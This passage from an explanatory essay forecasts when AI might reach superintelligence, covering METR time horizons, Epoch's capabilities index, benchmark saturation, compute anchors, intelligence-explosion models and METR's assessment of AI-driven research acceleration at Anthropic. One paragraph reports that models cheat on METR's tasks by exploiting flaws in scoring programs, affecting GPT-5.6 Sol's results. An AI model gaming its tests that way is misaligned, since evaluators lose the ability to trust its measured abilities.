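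Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR had just expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new set but 109 days on the old one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

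The recent acceleration looks real even if we ignore the easy range, which could have inflated the trend because the models of early 2024 were still in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed that range. From that model to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least four times in about 14 months, or at least once every three and a half months on average.

The current pace of growth in time horizons may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, attributes part of that pace to developers' rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this spending makes up a large share of developers' computing budgets, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. The post therefore predicts that horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027.

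METR's newest results don't show a slowdown yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in this update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take people about a working week, and horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal cites another news outlet for these figures, but they fit the older ones. Going from a horizon of 16 hours in April to 40 in September would take 1.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

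### Extending the line to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% is 16 hours, so it would have to double about seven times to reach a working year (log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7).

| Starting point | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, April 2026 | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
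| 3.1 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 9.3 | 37 months (May 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 5.6 | 23 months (August 2028) | 40 months (January 2030) |

The last row assumes that Astra's working week is a 50% figure.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research, or lengthen if computing power runs short or governments intervene. The dates also assume that human working time remains a good guide to difficulty for tasks hundreds of times longer than most that METR has tested, and that some tasks that long cannot be split into shorter ones.

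The starting points are uncertain too. METR's January set has 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month pace. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

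Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model can get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs and has people review and rescore them, but the measured horizon depends on which runs the reviewers catch and how they count them. In June 2026, cheating affected the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR said the resulting figures were not robust. The problem is worst for long tasks, which are so few that rescoring a handful can move the whole curve.

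Even a perfectly measured 2,000-hour horizon would not amount to superintelligence, because METR's scale consists only of tasks that people can do, graded by how long people need. A model that did a year of a competent contractor's work in a few weeks would be superhuman in speed, but not necessarily in quality.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and the AI doesn't have to work with anyone else. Witkin lists these and other differences from real work, which METR acknowledged, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

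METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, such as operating a computer and driving a car. It found similar exponential trends in time horizon, but at very different levels, and the data were often poorer. The growth therefore isn't limited to one set of software tasks, but a horizon measured on those tasks can't be applied to other work.

AI companies' own records provide a better test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

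Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. That is nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, though from a much lower level. Part of the difference in level arises because METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project. Naam notes that someone who knows it might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take an OpenAI employee four, which isn't so far from the two-hour horizon in October.

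Reliability is a bigger problem. On the same fitted curve, the 80% horizon hardly improved, from about 12 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Naam's own estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than these, and that the gap is widening.

If the gap stayed at 40-fold, it would delay the year-long horizon by just over five doublings, or 21 months at a four-month pace. But if real 80% horizons keep growing only as fast as OpenAI's figures imply, they would take about 18 years to reach 2,000 hours, which puts the date in the mid-2040s. This later date is weakly supported because it relies on two points seven months apart, read off a curve at task lengths well below the shortest OpenAI reported, and employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, a single year of data from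 one company is compatible with reaching a year-long horizon in either 2028 or 2045, depending on how reliable the AI has to be.

How much reliability matters depends on the work. A mathematician can discard nine wrong proofs if a computer can verify the tenth. Reliability matters more when a company lets an agent run expensive experiments, because the company also pays for the ones that fail.

Work that requires judgement is harder still to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that for its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are getting better at evaluation design, though. METR rated last year's models "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude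 Opus 5.5, borderline.

METR also tried to measure open-ended research by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that each further 1% cut took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on the record. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 made no real progress. If METR's very uncertain cost estimate is right, people would have achieved about 4% for the same money. The models' gains were small, but contestants had already used the easy ideas, and more recent models might do better.

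### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks of known length. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, instead combines scores from many existing benchmarks into one number per model. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

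GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch's analyses put the recent rate of improvement at 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, horizons should double roughly every four months, which matches the direct estimates. The match is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence about real work, since both measures rely on tests with checkable answers. METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's version of the index, warning that it might exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha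 puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If the index kept rising at 14 points a year, the best model would score about 300 by 2036. Nobody can tell from that score whether the model would be superintelligent, because no score on the index marks the level of a human expert, let alone a level far beyond one. The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so Epoch could add 1,000 points to every model and every benchmark without changing any prediction. The scores therefore show only which models are ahead and by how much.

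Epoch could add people to the scale by giving them the same tests, but the human score would depend on whom it tested and in which subjects. The index also can't distinguish between two models that get every question right on every benchmark, even if one is vastly more capable.

### Hard tests that did not last

AI scores on new tests keep rising toward the maximum, which limits how long each test can measure progress. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. The best AI model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard software.

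The same model scored 99.9% that day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. But the gap shows that much of an apparent weakness can lie in the software around a model, so a low score is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, took only a little longer to saturate. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6%), and then solved a problem that no AI had solved before. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the test saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and dropped some from Tier 4, so the scores aren't exactly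 comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

These results are a reason to doubt any prediction that AI won't beat a particular benchmark for a decade, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Designers choose problems that current models fail, so scores on new tests start near zero, then rise quickly once developers work out how to train for that kind of problem. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would also only match what people can do. Progress on FrontierMath is more impressive because few people could solve even a small part of it, but people chose the problems, and a computer can check the answers.

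### Comparing computers with the brain

Long before METR's trend existed, forecasters tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom started from about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals a second, and counted each signal as about five bits. Multiplying these gives around 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing power needed to do the retina's job and scaling it up to the whole brain.

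Bostrom then assumed that computing power would keep doubling every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the fastest computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He expected programmers to develop the necessary software partly by copying how the brain learns, and argued that there was a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of this century. In a later postscript, he clarified that he thought superintelligence had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

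The hardware forecast was very good. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018. But human-level AI did not arrive at the same time, partly because a machine that computes as fast as a brain still has to learn what the brain has learned, and training takes far more computation than running the trained system.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" tried to estimate that missing quantity. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 30, so one lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations.

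Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between those two. She assumed a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain, then multiplied that computation by the number of training examples and the length of each one. The length was the most uncertain part, because a model might learn from every second of activity or only from the result of a task that lasts months.

She then estimated when the computation would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US GDP. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because progress had been faster than she expected.

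Her method could never give a precise date, because the result depends mostly on which anchor you believe. The two extreme anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or 56 doublings. Her inputs together allow about 1.3 doublings a year while spending is still growing, so that gap is more than 40 years of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in a 2021 essay that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs.

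We can now check part of the range. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run by 2022 without producing transformative AI, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. No training run has come near 10⁴¹ operations, yet agents already complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. That makes the most demanding anchors look much too pessimistic and favours dates earlier than Cotra's original median. But this evidence doesn't show whether more computation will close the remaining gap in judgement and reliability, or whether closing it will take new ideas.

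## Could AI that improves AI carry machines far past human level?

Extrapolating from past results means assuming that the pace of research won't change much. If AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI, that pace should rise, and machines might go from human level to far beyond it within a year or two. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Whether that speed-up keeps growing depends mostly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much research is possible without more computing power for experiments.

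### Good's argument, with rates added

I. J. Good's 1965 article on ultraintelligent machines contains the original argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

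The argument shows that the process could start, but not how fast it would go. If each generation brings half the improvement of the one before, the improvements can continue forever, but their total will never exceed twice the first one. Good also began with a machine already far more intelligent than people, whereas today's forecasters begin with AI that only helps human researchers.

The modern version of the argument therefore specifies a rate. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power. *S* doubles when developers can get the same performance from half as many chips. Let *R* be research effort. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to

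*R*^*a* / *S*^*b*.

The exponent *a* measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people supply the effort, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI supplies it, each doubling of *S* lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* then becomes proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before.

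| *a* | *b* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 48 months | 75 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen because software must eventually reach some limit to its efficiency, but a great deal of progress could happen before then. In the bottom row, progress still becomes very slow even though AI does all of the research, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

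Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The owner could run a thousand times as many copies, or train a new model as if she had a thousand times as many chips. This does not mean the AI would be a thousand times as intelligent, and nobody knows how much the quality of its thinking would improve.

Under the formula, a one-time productivity gain also speeds up growth only temporarily. If AI tripled every researcher's output and then stopped improving, software would improve faster for a while, but this would use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth would gradually return to its old rate. For the acceleration to last, AI would have to help more each year.

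### Which side of the line is AI research on?

The ratio *a*/*b* determines the answer, and it can be estimated from history. If software has improved and research effort has grown, both at steady rates, then *R*^*a* / *S*^*b* must have stayed constant, so *a*/*b* equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort. For example, if effort doubled once a year and software doubled 1.2 times a year, the ratio would be 1.2.

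In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, estimated this ratio for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central estimate of about 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates lean slightly towards acceleration, but they're compatible with either row of the table.

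Even a ratio of 1.2 doesn't guarantee a sudden explosion. With *a* = 1, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and ten doublings would take just over six years if the first took 12 months. But full automation would probably shorten the first doubling. If that doubling took two months, all ten would take about a year.

Davidson calculated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years' worth into that time. At the recent pace, three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A jump of that size within a year would be enormous, but it might not take a machine of roughly human ability to superintelligence.

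### What METR found at Anthropic

These estimates describe a loop that would be complete only once AI did all the research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records for signs of a partial loop already running. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, code output, surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

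For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, grew before and after October 2025. METR dated each model by when most employees got access to it rather than by its public release, so it could include internal models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026.

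The later growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to analyse the data. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

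*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. That could mean Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case some of the acceleration was only catching up.

Anthropic may have made one big jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, rather than speeding up continuously. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. A jump *alone* is less plausible, because the newer internal models' scores kept rising quickly after it. But if dprkay's line is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

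METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

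METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers largely have to take METR's word for the 80% figure.

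There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own prediction. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on the companies' goodwill, which critics see as a weakness in an independent check.

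Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A separate document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

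That threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress" as a milestone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions: overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

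Other companies describe something similar. therandomarchivist's newsletter *2027* reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated its new model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The framework's "Critical" level, for a model that can replace the researchers, was well above that. The newsletter also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). Neither statement includes a measurement comparable to METR's.

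### Why doubling the pace takes so much AI labour

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling the speed of each researcher. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become.

AI improves partly because developers train on more chips and partly because they find better methods. Since growth in training compute didn't speed up, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. If they normally contribute 60% of progress, they would have to contribute about 2.7 times as much to double the overall pace, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.

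Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the acceleration in methods, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Researchers have also used up easy ideas faster than usual for several months, so she guesses that the factor is now about 10.

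Cotra compares a factor of 10 here to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, which is different from having ten times as many employees. Her estimate is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, though neither number is very reliable.

If AI continues to make researchers faster, better models will arrive sooner and speed researchers up further. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive because it assumes that the loop keeps strengthening and that nothing other than the labour supply starts to limit progress.

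### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's findings into dates. They multiplied METR's estimate of the acceleration by its 80% guess and added 1, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They then estimated when AI will reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
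|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
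| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method assumes that the faster pace of the past year continues unchanged until AI's judgement about research is good enough, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The labour method extrapolates the staff's self-reports, which doubled in a few months from about 6 with Claude Mythos 5 to about 12 with the best internal model. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had used a similar method for coding. It extrapolated the uplift *minus one*, because an uplift of one means that AI isn't helping.

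The automation method starts from Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI assists with, leads or does alone. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected the same record forward and found AI leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The method based on index points gives December if the staff's self-reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since.

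Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the loop of AI improving AI. That condition is much of what sceptics dispute, so the model estimates how fast an explosion might be, not whether one will happen.

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions. The group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. But in August the model gave a very low probability to a speed-up that large, so this filter discards nearly all the futures that were likely under the model. Either the model or the 1.7 estimate may be wrong, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 makes an error in the estimate quite possible.

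When the group also required the speed-up to be 1.2 in May, the simulations produced later dates. This is because most of the simulated futures that reached 1.7 in November were growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

These methods helped the group reach its forecasts of a SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, if nobody slows development. Most of the six methods depend on data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate, so they provide less evidence than six independent methods would. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will be too early.

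Christiano gives a similar estimate, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Patel makes a case for around 2030. thezvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it's only a realistic possibility. Many of the forecasters know each other well (Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

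### Can AI labour outrun the supply of chips?

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and AI labour doesn't create chips. How much this limits progress depends on how easily labour can replace computing power (the elasticity of substitution). In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024.

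Their two models gave opposite answers. In the basic model, the elasticity was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace computing power. The second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and its elasticity was about zero. Research would then need labour and computing power in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone would achieve nothing. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between these models.

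Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally in the feedback formula, as they do in Cotra's calculation, and that the supply of chips is fixed. When *S* doubles, labour doubles but the number of chips does not, so research effort rises only with the square root of *S*. AI research then accelerates only if *a*/2 is larger than *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, as in the top row of the earlier table, there would no longer be an explosion, and every doubling would take 12 months. With Davidson's central ratio of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

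But better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of *S* lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the original condition applies again, and *a* only has to exceed *b*. This depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If an idea that works on a small model usually works on a large one, researchers can use efficiency gains to learn more from the same chips, but the gains help much less if researchers can only learn what they need from frontier models, which keep growing.

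Anthropic could be near the start of an explosion in AI progress or close to a ceiling, and its experience doesn't settle which. The numbers fit Cotra's assumptions, but they also fit Amdahl's law if AI speeds up about half of the work twelvefold. On Cotra's assumptions, a hundredfold gain in labour would make methods improve ten times as fast and speed up overall progress more than sixfold. Under Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast labour would only raise the overall speed-up from 1.9 to about 2.1, unless AI took on more of the remaining half.

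In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that computing power explains more of the recent acceleration than METR's headline suggests. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a likely cause. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became more doubtful. If he is right, researchers sped up less than Cotra calculates, and the acceleration will depend on how many more chips Anthropic can buy. METR saw Anthropic's figures on computing power and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't see how it separated the effects of AI and computing power.

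Code output also provides evidence about bottlenecks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure. If each line of code was as good and as concise as before, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

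Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time at all, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would double the code she produces. She could produce eight times as much only if she changed how she works, perhaps by replacing some of the other work with more code.

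She might also write code that she wouldn't have bothered with before. A reader of Kwa's note described this happening at work, where his team could test more product ideas for less money but found good ones about as often as before. The amount of merged code could therefore grow eightfold while useful discoveries grew far less. By Cotra's arithmetic, even doubling researchers' output would make overall AI progress only about 1.25 times as fast.

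### Self-reports and research judgement

The factor of 12 comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, and a randomised trial it ran in 2025 supports that caution. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

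Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend on the question asked as well as on who answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had the same effect as making every employee work four times as fast at everything.

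Exaggeration would weaken the case for a loop but not destroy it. If the true factor is 4 instead of 12, Cotra's assumptions still imply that AI speeds up overall progress by about 1.6 times. The labour-uplift forecast would be weakened most, but only if the exaggeration is growing. If people overstate their gains by the same proportion every time, the true factor still doubled when the reported one rose from 6 to 12.

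Deciding what to try may be a more serious obstacle. An agent that can run any experiment overnight will waste most of its computing power if it chooses poor experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results, and a check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's staff now use better models. Still, METR's November tests found the same weakness in newer models, which produced no useful designs for evaluations.

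These failures cast some doubt on the AI Futures Project's earliest date. In the typical simulation behind its February 2027 median, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. People who saw AI propose experiments that autumn probably would not have said it was that good.

A lab can partly make up for poor judgement with quantity, since cheap labour lets it try ideas it would once have skipped. But this uses more computing power, which may be scarce. A lab can also leave the judgement to people, as Anthropic mostly does. Its staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than independent AI research, though there were signs that independent research would soon matter more. As long as people make the important choices, their speed limits how fast AI can improve AI.

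### Is the loop too weak?

Naam thinks the feedback exists but is too weak to produce an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues took the same view in a September 2026 paper. In the formula, this means a better model increases research effort so little that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain. Naam relies mainly on the OpenAI and Google figures described earlier. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably complete has grown far more slowly than METR's trend, when it should be rising steeply if AI were rapidly taking over research.

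But how often an agent finishes a task without help matters more for replacing researchers than for speeding them up. An agent that fails a third of the time can still save its user days of work if she can quickly spot the failures. Naam also uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. His finding and METR's could therefore both be true.

If AI assistance can double the pace but reliability barely improves, the speed-up should level off once people have handed over everything they can easily check. If reliability catches up, people will no longer limit the pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2027 would help distinguish these cases, particularly if the company redacted less of the evidence.

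Even a loop strong enough to produce a SAR might not produce a superintelligence soon afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a SAR to a TED-AI is one more problem in AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings both closer. Tadepalli objects that this is the assumption that people with later forecasts dispute. They expect the step to need data from fields outside AI research. METR's assessment contains no evidence on whether it does.

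AI research suits AI unusually well because it happens on computers and an experiment can return a score within hours. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and a negotiator sees only one outcome of each deal. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn such work from far fewer examples, as people do. If it can't, the world could have one in 2027 and still wait many years for a machine that surpasses the best doctors and negotiators.

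## How could progress stay modest for another decade?

Modest progress could mean that AI abilities level off near today's, or that they keep rising through 2036 without far exceeding those of the best people at most cognitive work.

Few people who publish forecasts expect AI's abilities to level off. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the feedback from AI research is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, yet he still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends one of the best-known arguments for gradual change, that people will absorb AI much as they absorbed earlier technologies, but makes an exception for something like recursive self-improvement. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve enough to far exceed human abilities.

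### If money, power and chips run short

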